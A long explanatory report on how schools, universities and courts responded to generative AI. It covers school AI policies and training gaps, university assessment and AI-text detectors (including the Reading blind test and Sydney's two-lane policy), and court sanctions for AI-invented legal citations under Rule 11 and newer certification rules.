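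The interviews help explain the order. Nine of the 11 leaders were putting more effort into helping teachers use AI than into writing rules for pupils, mostly because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier. One wondered how to write a policy for something "eternally redefining itself". All 11 had volunteered to talk and none ran a large district, so they may have been keener on AI than most leaders.

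*More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025) reported that 48% of about 300 districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from a year earlier. The training varied widely. Of 14 districts that RAND interviewed, some held day-long sessions and others sent short items by email, and all but one made the training voluntary. From districts' own plans, RAND projected that nearly three quarters would have trained teachers by autumn 2025. That projection is probably too high, because districts' 2023 plans had implied 60% by summer 2024, 12 points more than the actual figure that autumn.

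Principals were more likely than teachers or pupils to report a rule on AI. In RAND's surveys of the 2024–25 school year, which reached more than 16,000 people, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI. Only 34% of teachers knew of one on AI and academic honesty, and most of those called it limited, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* More than 80% of pupils said no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. By December 2025, only about one in three middle and high school pupils said their school had a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, according to a RAND survey reported by K-12 Dive. The questions differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

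Unclear rules account for part of the loss. In December 2024, 60% of 990 teachers, principals and administrators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them, and 60% disagreed that it had made them clear to pupils (Langreo, 2025, *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students*). A technology coach in Virginia wrote that schools feared getting a policy wrong or setting a precedent they would have to revise.

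Two figures from 2026 seem to contradict each other. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, found that nearly 80% of district technology leaders reported having guidelines on AI. In February and March, Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,069 teachers for the Walton Family Foundation. According to Education Week, 48% of the teachers said they had received only informal guidance, and 34% said they had received none.

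Both can be true, since CoSN asked the people whose job includes writing such guidelines, and Gallup asked the people who are supposed to receive them. Gallup also asked about guidance on using AI in teachers' own work, such as grading or tutoring, and a district might have guidelines on pupils' cheating but none on that. A teacher who has never had a meeting about the guidelines on a district website may also consider them informal, or not notice them at all. But wording alone can't explain so wide a gap. If guidelines covered about 80% of teachers, fewer than one in four of those teachers could have received formal guidance on their own work, because only 18% of all teachers had.

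### Rich and poor districts

Wealthier districts and schools did more to prepare teachers for AI. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. If districts kept to their plans, nearly all low-poverty districts and six in ten high-poverty ones would have done so by autumn 2025. In the 2023–24 school year, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools said that their school or district gave guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools, according to *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI*, from the California School Boards Association.

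Melissa Diliberti of RAND attributed the difference to time and money for experiments. Her colleague Julia Kaufman suggested it also arose because teachers and principals in poorer schools used AI less, so nobody was pressing for guidance. Diliberti also cautioned that researchers had found no clear link between greater reliance on AI tools and better teaching, so a gap in training may not lead to a gap in learning. The disadvantage is easier to see with homework rules. Chatbots are free, so pupils in a poor district can get one on the same day as everyone else, but their teachers may get the rules a year or more later.

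### Use, rules and the three lags

The next table compares AI use in schools with school rules on AI, and all its figures come from RAND. The respondents and the question wording changed between survey rounds, so the table shows the direction of changes better than their exact size.

| When | Use of AI | Rules and training |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 18% of teachers used it in teaching | 5% of districts had a policy for pupils; 23% had trained teachers |
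| 2023–24 school year | 25% of English, maths and science teachers | 18% of principals reported guidance |
| 2024–25 school year | 53% of English, maths and science teachers; 54% of pupils | 45% of principals reported a policy |
| December 2025 | 46% of middle school and 63% of high school pupils used it for homework | About a third of these pupils reported a schoolwide rule |

Over one year, the share of principals reporting guidance or a policy on AI rose by 27 percentage points, and the share of teachers using AI rose by 28. This suggests that rules spread about as fast as teachers' use of AI. Pupils' use grew at a similar pace. Between May and December 2025, the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools. Only 9% of middle school pupils and 7% of high school pupils told RAND that their school allowed AI for homework.

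The recognition lag for big-city districts was only weeks. The rule lag is harder to measure. In summer 2025, nearly half of teachers, principals and district leaders told Education Week that their district or school had no AI policy, so the typical school system got its first one around then, a rule lag of about two and a half years. New York's rule lag was almost zero if the 2023 block counts as the rule, and 44 months if only the 2026 moratorium does.

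The compliance lag has not ended, because pupils must know that a rule exists to follow it, and at the last count most did not know of one. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, so the total lag for American schools is at least four years.

School systems typically adopted their first AI policy around July 2025, when ChatGPT agent was released. Whether agents made a policy out of date depends on its content. A rule that pupils must write the first draft unaided applies whatever software they have, but lists of banned websites had begun to fail even without agents, as Los Angeles found in its first term.

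### Was that slow for schools?

Schools can reasonably argue that guidance on AI spread quickly by the standards of education. The share of districts training teachers on AI doubled in a year, and the number of states with guidance rose from 27 to about 36 in nine months. By comparison, the first state law restricting phones in class, Florida's, came in 2023, sixteen years after the first iPhone. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, a training organisation for teachers, pointed out to Langreo that schools were also dealing with weak attainment, pupils' mental health and staff shortages. Pat Yongpradit, who led an initiative called TeachAI, argued that a district has to learn about the technology before it can write good policy. New York's first ban supports his argument, since the city acted before it had learned much and reversed the ban within five months.

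AI rules came faster than phone rules, but that comparison leaves out how quickly pupils took up AI. The learning argument also doesn't explain why New York, which had experts, a Policy Lab and many classroom examples in the years after 2023, published nothing for the whole system until 2026.

Pressure from parents and teachers finally moved the city. A coalition calling for a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms formed in autumn 2025, and within a year it had won half of what it wanted. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher and member, told Mills Rodrigo that the movement's speed had surprised him and reflected what people were seeing in their schools. The coalition's response fits OpenAI's idea that people adjust to AI by living with it, although these parents and teachers argued from that experience for keeping AI away from children.

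## How teachers and universities changed assessment

Schools can manage without a homework exercise because the teacher sees the same pupils in class the next day. Universities rely more on unsupervised work. They award degrees partly on the basis of essays, reports and take-home examinations, and employers, hospitals and licensing bodies then trust those degrees.

### What unsupervised work is meant to prove

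An examiner who gives an essay a high mark is also judging its author: a student who had not understood the subject would probably not have produced it. The strength of that inference depends on a ratio:

R = P(good essay | the student understands) / P(good essay | the student does not)

Suppose nine in ten students who understand a topic write a good essay on it, but only one in ten of those who don't. A good essay is then strong evidence of understanding, because students who understand the topic are nine times as likely to write one. If a chatbot lets eight in ten of the students who don't understand hand in a good essay too, that ratio falls to about 1.1, and the examiner learns almost nothing from a good essay, however carefully they mark.

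Students could always pay someone to write for them, but that took several days. ChatGPT did it free in seconds, and it arrived when universities were unusually vulnerable because many of their exams were online. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) note in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* that the pandemic pushed exams online in 2020. Many universities kept them online, partly because students liked the format and partly to save the expense of examination halls.

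It is hard to say how many students cheat with AI. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reported in 2025 that 88% of the undergraduates it surveyed had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. But much of that use was for explanations and summaries, and only 18% had put AI text directly into their submissions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cited surveys designed to make misconduct easier to admit, in which 20% to 34% of college students reported using AI to cheat.

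### The blind test at Reading

In the summer of 2023, Peter Scarfe and Etienne Roesch submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to five modules of a psychology degree at their own university, Reading in England. They used accounts the university had created for 33 fictitious students. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts for the same exams, which they took at home, with either two and a half hours for four short answers or eight hours for a 1,500-word essay. Scarfe and Roesch pasted each question into GPT-4 with a standard prompt and submitted the answers almost unedited.

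The markers did not know about the test. The university's misconduct rules already banned AI in these examinations. Markers had guidance on signs of cheating, such as answers that seemed too good to be true, but the marking systems had no AI detector.

The markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for any reason and mentioned AI in only two cases, so 94% passed unnoticed. All four were short answers. None of the 17 essays was flagged, even though the essay system compared each one with a large database of existing text. On average, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than the students' work, which in Britain means a little more than five percentage points. Scarfe and colleagues also compared the AI scripts in each module with random groups of the same number of student scripts, and the AI group had the higher median mark in 83.4% of these comparisons.

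GPT-4 did worse than the students only in the final-year module, where it had just three scripts. Scarfe and colleagues expected models to get better at abstract reasoning and harder to detect, so a university that took this result to mean advanced work was safe might have been wrong. The test covered one department, and some of the real students had probably used AI too. Nobody had asked the markers to look for AI, so the test did not measure how well they could detect it if they tried.

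The best later evidence on whether people can recognise AI writing is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), in which five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy rated how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. A commercial detector classified half of the essays as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have found the AI one more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the detector classified as human-written about a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI, and one officer judged nearly every essay to be probably human. The officers had some ability to recognise AI writing, but it was not reliable enough for a university to base an accusation on.

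### Detectors and false accusations

Software seemed to offer firmer proof. Many early AI detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N words a probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave each word a one-in-ten chance, and 100 if it gave each word a one-in-a-hundred chance. Chatbots build sentences from likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Writing by people who use a small, common vocabulary also has low perplexity.

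In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found that AI detectors often mistook non-native speakers' writing for AI text. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI text, against about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. This suggests that plain wording triggered the detectors, although ChatGPT had in fact edited those essays. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, already four years old, to calculate their scores.

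A detector can also do harm without any such bias, because most students in a class may be innocent. Let b be the share of essays that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human essays it flags by mistake. Then

innocent share of flagged essays = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d × b]

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector trained on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topics. The detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 26 AI essays and 81 human ones, so about three in four accusations would be false.

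Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and check essays, at first said its detector caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. It later admitted to "different results" in real use, according to Scarfe and colleagues. The third row of the table uses error rates from a 2026 test of Pangram, a newer commercial detector, on abstracts of health science papers.

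| Detector | AI essays flagged, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| Turnitin, by its first claims | 97 | up to 9 | up to 8% |
| Pangram, tested in 2026 | 55 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |

These shares depend on how common cheating is. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, up to a third of Turnitin's flags would be false at its claimed rates. An honest student's risk of a false flag on each essay is f, however many classmates cheat, and it builds up over a degree. At 1% an essay, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors fall at random. They probably don't, so the risk is lower for most students and much higher for those whose style the software mistakes for AI.

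Universities widely adopted AI detectors. Turnitin said it had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). If students wrote 90% of those themselves, a 1% false positive rate would mean 585,000 essays wrongly flagged as AI-written. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee made a similar calculation when it switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so the same rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Curtin University in Australia switched off the same tool in January 2026.

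OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch, citing its low accuracy. It had warned users not to base decisions mainly on the tool. The detector fell short of the 99.9% accuracy that OpenAI had set in 2019 as the standard for a working detector. Its withdrawal left teachers without a detector from ChatGPT's maker.

Detectors have since improved, at least at avoiding false accusations. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have used AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%, counting only labels that meant AI had written an essay outright. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the error rate per essay was lower. They found no higher error rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave them free access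 to its software, but the pre-ChatGPT essays are a fair test, and anyone with old student work could repeat it.

Detectors now make different errors. When the researchers also counted essays that the software labelled as a mixture of human and AI text, false flags rose sharply. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the source of the table's Pangram figures, reported that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The miss rate also depended strongly on which model rewrote the abstract. A university that buys a detector therefore has to assume that its accuracy can change whenever a developer releases a new model.

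Light editing with AI is harder still to police, because many universities allow it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Pangram's rate for light edits is close to its rate for full rewrites in the other test, though the two tests used different texts. If the rules permit some AI help, a tutor cannot tell from a detector's result whether a student broke them, even if the detector never flags human writing.

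### Bans, supervision and Sydney's two lanes

Some institutions simply forbade AI. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied had long made applicants sign a statement that they had written their own essays. From 2023 the statement also covered generative AI, but nobody checked whether applicants complied. The share of applicants with at least one essay written mainly by AI grew by about 20 percentage points a year, to 56% in 2025.

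The ban had an unplanned effect. Applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants, by about 3.5 percentage points for a typical AI user. In the experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for the detector's result and the quality of the writing. So an applicant could be rated lower because an officer suspected AI use, without being accused and given a chance to respond.

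The University of Sydney based its assessment policy on the premise that a rule is not worth having if nobody can check whether students follow it. The policy sorts every assessment into one of two lanes. Lane 1 consists of supervised, in-person assessments that verify what each student can do, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. Lane 2 consists of unsupervised work meant to help students learn. According to the university's slides on the policy, staff may not restrict AI use in Lane 2. They can give any advice about good and bad uses, but they have to assume that students have AI.

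Most AI rules elsewhere try to limit how students use AI in coursework, so that a student may brainstorm with a chatbot but not draft with it, or correct grammar but not structure. The University of Sydney dropped these limits for Lane 2 work, where students may use AI, because staff cannot tell whether students follow them. One objection is that marks for this work can no longer separate students who understand the material from students who don't, so they are weak evidence that a student has earned a degree. The scheme answers this only if the supervised Lane 1 assessments are hard enough, and count for enough, that nobody can pass a degree without the knowledge it certifies.

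Supervised assessment takes a lot of staff time. A 20-minute oral examination for each of the 295 students in the largest module of the Reading test would take one examiner 98 hours, not counting marking or a second opinion. Written examinations need halls and invigilators, and many students find them harder to attend because of illness, disability or work. The University of Sydney limits the load by running Lane 1 mainly at the level of the whole degree, according to its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, so a faculty can check essential skills at a few points over three years instead of in every unit.

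The University of Sydney set out to move all its assessments into the two lanes, with 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment. Staff were to reclassify units for the second semester of 2025 and then for the first semester of 2026. A lecturer can relabel a take-home essay as Lane 2 in a minute, but building the supervised assessment that must now serve the essay's former purpose takes far longer. Sydney's slides list redesign as a separate, later stage.

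In June 2024 Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, asked every provider for a plan to deal with the risk AI posed to its qualifications. In September 2025 it acknowledged in guidance that universities cannot reliably detect AI use in unsupervised work, and urged them to redesign assessment.

British bodies mostly gave advice. The Quality Assurance Agency, which advises universities on standards, published a briefing on AI and cheating in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. That July the Russell Group, an association of 24 research universities, agreed principles that included adapting teaching and assessment to AI. Neither the briefing nor the principles required universities to return to in-person exams. The University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test* reports that the university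 issued new advice to staff and students after the test.

### Agents and the online degree

The University of Sydney's two-lane assessment policy took effect in August 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Students using a chatbot still had to copy and paste every question and answer, which is tedious across a semester of weekly quizzes and forum posts, but an agent can do this for them. Its logins and clicks also look like participation, so the course software's activity log becomes weaker evidence that a student took part.

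The University of Sydney saw some of this before ChatGPT agent appeared. Its April 2025 staff briefing gave examples of AI completing quizzes automatically, writing laboratory reports, and transcribing and assisting in online oral examinations (University of Sydney, 2025). The oral example matters most because teachers who distrust an essay are usually advised to talk to the student. The briefing gave no estimate of how many students used these tools.

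On campus, AI agents do not undermine Lane 1, since they cannot help a student in a supervised room without a device, but an online degree may have no such room. The University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* defines secure assessment as "in-person supervised assessment" and notes the limits of security in remote examinations. It predicted that all online programmes would probably need in-person assessment by 2027, perhaps at examination centres, at partner institutions or during short residential courses. Many people study online because they cannot travel, so this would take away part of what they signed up for.

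### What AI does to learning

Sydney's open lane is based on the assumption that students learn something while they have AI at hand. The best-known test of that assumption took place in a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about 50 maths classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, to one of three groups. The first had only textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions that included the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers.

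Each class had four 90-minute sessions, in which the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems with the help assigned to their group, and then everyone took a closed-book test on very similar problems. On the practice problems, pupils with textbooks averaged 0.28 out of 1. GPT Base raised that by 0.137 (48%) and GPT Tutor by 0.361 (127%). On the closed-book test, the textbook group averaged 0.32. The GPT Base group scored 0.054 (17%) lower, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

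The pupils' messages help explain the drop. Pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and the researchers concluded that they had used it as a crutch. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its errors did not seem to be the main reason pupils learned less. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, which is a problem for any policy that leaves them to judge how to use AI.

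That evidence came from one school and four sessions. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, the gap between the two kinds of problem did not change.

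When students had to remember what they had studied, on supervised questions that the platform assigned at random, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who previously had an even chance, that means about a 43% chance. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to explain these opposite results except by outside help. But the supervised result rests on fewer than 7,000 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 44% fall to a 2% fall. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the finding does little to promote the product. AI agents can operate web pages, so they may soon be able to do the graph problems too, and the comparison would then no longer work.

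Other trials are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on unaided tests straight afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students apparently chose how to use it, so the more diligent ones may have chosen tutoring. An exploratory trial in British schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), found that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, helped pupils correct their mistakes as well as human tutors alone did, but it measured only immediate results.

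These results conflict less than they seem to, because learning held up or improved where the software withheld answers or students used it to explain things, and suffered or gained only briefly where the software did the work for them. How the software is designed and how students use it seem to matter more than which model it runs on. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and studies that used GPT-4, and suggested that ordinary teaching tasks rarely needed the stronger model. If so, early experience with teaching uses should carry over to later models, unlike experience with detectors.

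### How long universities took

British universities received an official warning about AI within two months of ChatGPT's release, so the problem was recognised quickly, but rules that staff could enforce took much longer. According to the University of Sydney's slides, its teaching staff asked in 2023 what to do "if we can't out-design or out-run AI". EDUtech Talks' *University of Sydney Leads the Way with AI-Integrated Assessments Policy* (2024) reported the university's answer in November 2024, two years after the release. Sydney allowed AI by default outside examinations and tests from early 2025, and introduced its two-lane assessment system that August, 32 months after the release.

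Sydney's schedule gives a total compliance lag of about 39 months if a label on every unit is enough, or at least 49 months if online students must also sit a supervised assessment. Sydney moved earlier than most, so a typical university has probably taken longer.

The American master's programme had a rule against AI within about a year, but breaches rose every year. It overhauled its admissions process in 2025, after Isley and colleagues showed staff their results. This gives some support to the idea that institutions learn by living with a technology, but the programme took three years to act and needed an outside research team to get there.

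Universities already knew how to run supervised exams, having held them in examination halls until 2020. By the summer of 2023, the University of Reading had evidence that its markers could not spot AI-written answers in take-home exams. Universities were slow to return to supervised exams mostly because they first had to convince themselves that cheaper remedies would not work, and then had to find the rooms and staff.

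## How courts punish invented citations

Courts were better placed to adapt than universities, because a judge can look up a case that a chatbot may have invented, while a lecturer usually cannot prove that a chatbot wrote an essay. Lawyers also already had to vouch for what they signed. If early experience with weak models helps any institution adapt, it should have helped courts. Judges acted within months of ChatGPT's release, but three and a half years after the first punishment, the number of new cases of invented citations is still rising.

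### From a chatbot to a judge

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, with references that let readers find the text. When someone files a brief (a written argument to the court) containing a reference that a chatbot invented, the other side's lawyers look for the case so they can answer the argument, and they can't find it. Opponents catch most of these errors, according to the legal journalist David Lat (2026) in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*. The judge can then issue an order to show cause, which tells the person who signed the brief to explain why the court should not punish them.

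Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) traces one invented citation through a federal court in Brooklyn, where a video-game journalist was suing an online content creator for defamation. The journalist's side noticed signs of AI in several of the defendant's filings. One filing cited a nonexistent case, "A.M. v. City of New York", with a database number, to support a point about legal fees. The defence lawyer withdrew the citation and admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had not checked them before filing. A magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of federal cases, warned him that further errors would bring sanctions. In October 2026 Judge Margo Brodie held that the lawyer had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, but she too imposed no sanction.

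### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 applies to anyone who presents a paper in a civil case in a federal trial court, including people who represent themselves. By presenting it they certify four things:

1. They have no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
2. Existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims.
3. Their factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after investigation.
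4. The evidence, or a reasonable lack of information, justifies their denials.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who file a document certify that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Citing an invented case breaks this promise, because a decision that no court made is not existing law. A lawyer who honestly believed the case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it, and looking up a citation takes a minute or two.

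An opponent who wants a sanction must first send the motion to the offender and wait 21 days, during which the offender can avoid the sanction by withdrawing the filing. A judge can also act alone through an order to show cause, with no grace period. Either way, the penalty must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. It can be a fine, the opponent's legal fees or something other than money, but the judge cannot fine a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument. The judge may also find a breach and impose no penalty, as Brodie did.

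### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a 2019 flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he later said he had thought was a super search engine. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases and filed it on 1 March.

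The best known of the inventions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find it or most of the others. In April Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on holiday, though Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz then went back to ChatGPT for the texts, and the lawyers filed what it generated. The chatbot had also told Schwartz, when he asked, that *Varghese* was real.

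The clerk of the Atlanta court told Castel that it had no record of the case. Castel wrote in May that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus, and he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. On 22 June he fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every real judge whose name ChatGPT had attached to a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. Judges in his region must find bad faith before they fine lawyers under Rule 11 on their own initiative. Castel found it because the lawyers stood by the cases after 15 March instead of withdrawing them. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day he issued the fine, because it was filed too late.

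Courts therefore had almost no rule lag. LoDuca filed the brief three months after ChatGPT's release, and Castel punished it less than four months later under Rule 11, which dates from 1938. Newspapers around the world covered the case. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a law-review article on whether Rule 11 deters lawyers, treats *Mata* as a cautionary tale that should have taught the profession, but describes an "alarming rise" in invented citations since then.

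### What judges and bar associations added

Some judges decided before Castel ruled that Rule 11 was not enough. At the end of May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order, a judge's own rule for every case before them. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional database. Starr appears to have been the first judge to do this, according to Bloomberg Law. In April 2024 he said that he might drop the requirement once everyone knew about AI's faults, so he was using it mainly to inform lawyers.

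Other judges then set differing rules. The federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output, while a judge in Chicago forbids drafting memoranda with AI. Illinois's supreme court advised its judges not to demand disclosure, but several have demanded it anyway. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI orders, but one of its judges has told lawyers who cite nonexistent cases to expect sanctions, as the law firm Baker Botts reported in June 2026.

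The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that this patchwork of rules has achieved little. A court discovers that somebody ignored a disclosure rule only after the false case is in the file. A ban on drafting with AI still lets a lawyer do the research with a chatbot. And a lawyer careless enough to break Rule 11 will probably sign another certificate just as carelessly. The last point seems right for lawyers who never check anything, but a certificate that makes lawyers read about the problem might reach some who haven't heard that chatbots invent cases.

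In July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release, the American Bar Association, the country's main professional body for lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, which applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, and how much they should verify depends on the tool and the task. They must also correct false statements to a court, protect clients' secrets and charge fairly for work that AI has shortened. The opinion is not binding, because each state disciplines its own lawyers.

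England's High Court reached a similar conclusion in June 2025, in a judgment known as *Ayinde* that covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for tens of millions of pounds, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, because the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also listed heavier penalties, up to prosecution for contempt, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make people check citations. English judges and regulators had been publishing guidance for well over a year, and the court said that guidance alone had not worked.

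### What a signature should now certify

In 2026 Florida, Connecticut and a federal appeals court added a duty to check citations to their rules, as some federal trial courts had already done. On 28 May the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules so that anyone who signs a filing certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Florida Creates Statewide Standard For Artificial Intelligence Certification*, the amendment replaced differing local orders, and judges can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Mondaq gives 15 June as the effective date, but The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* gives 15 July.

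Connecticut's judges imposed a new duty on lawyers and self-represented people to verify every citation and piece of evidence that a generative AI tool produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In New York, a state court system committee preferred a certification that is implicit in signing any paper, Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reported.

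In September, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, drafted a rule that applied only to documents prepared with generative AI. One critic asked whether it would cover a lawyer who used AI just to fix grammar. The final version, Rule 46.5, came within three months and applies to every filing from 1 January 2027, whether or not AI was used (Baker Botts, *Every Cite, Every Time*, 2026). News reports, including Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026), described it as a rule for filings that use AI. Because the final rule applies regardless of AI use, nobody has to define AI, and the rule will not go out of date when the tools change.

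| Rule | In force | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Since 1938, largely in its present form since 1993 | The law supports the argument, after a reasonable inquiry |
| Florida | June or July 2026 | Authorities exist and the citations are accurate |
| Texas (draft) | Expected October 2026, not yet final on 1 December | Nobody made up the citations, quotations or holdings |
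| Tenth Circuit | January 2027 | A human checked that authorities exist, that quotations are accurate and that each authority supports its point |

The last column matters because a model can also misdescribe a real case. Under the Florida and Texas versions, a lawyer who cited a real decision for something it never held might not breach the new wording, though older duties would still apply. The Tenth Circuit's draft rule explicitly covers that error and would let the court treat the affected argument as abandoned. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* supported the draft but warned that a client could lose a good argument because of the lawyer's mistake. It also called the rule's effect on compliance unproven.

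The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring an AI certificate in November 2023. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and instead reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would be no excuse. Its notice cited the wrong rule, one on bankruptcy appeals, apparently because someone had left out a digit. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* credited a student, Utsav Gupta, with finding the error more than two years later. By then, a law firm and a judge had repeated it. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error, but the episode shows how a false reference can spread when readers trust its source.

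### The proposal to add a certificate to Rule 11

The day after Florida acted, Patricia Barksdale, a magistrate judge there, asked the federal judiciary to do the same. Her *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) proposed adding a fifth certification to Rule 11, with the same wording as Florida's, to prevent further standing orders by judges who saw a gap in the rule. The argument against her proposal is that the gap does not exist, since nobody can make a reasonable inquiry into the law without finding out whether a cited case is real.

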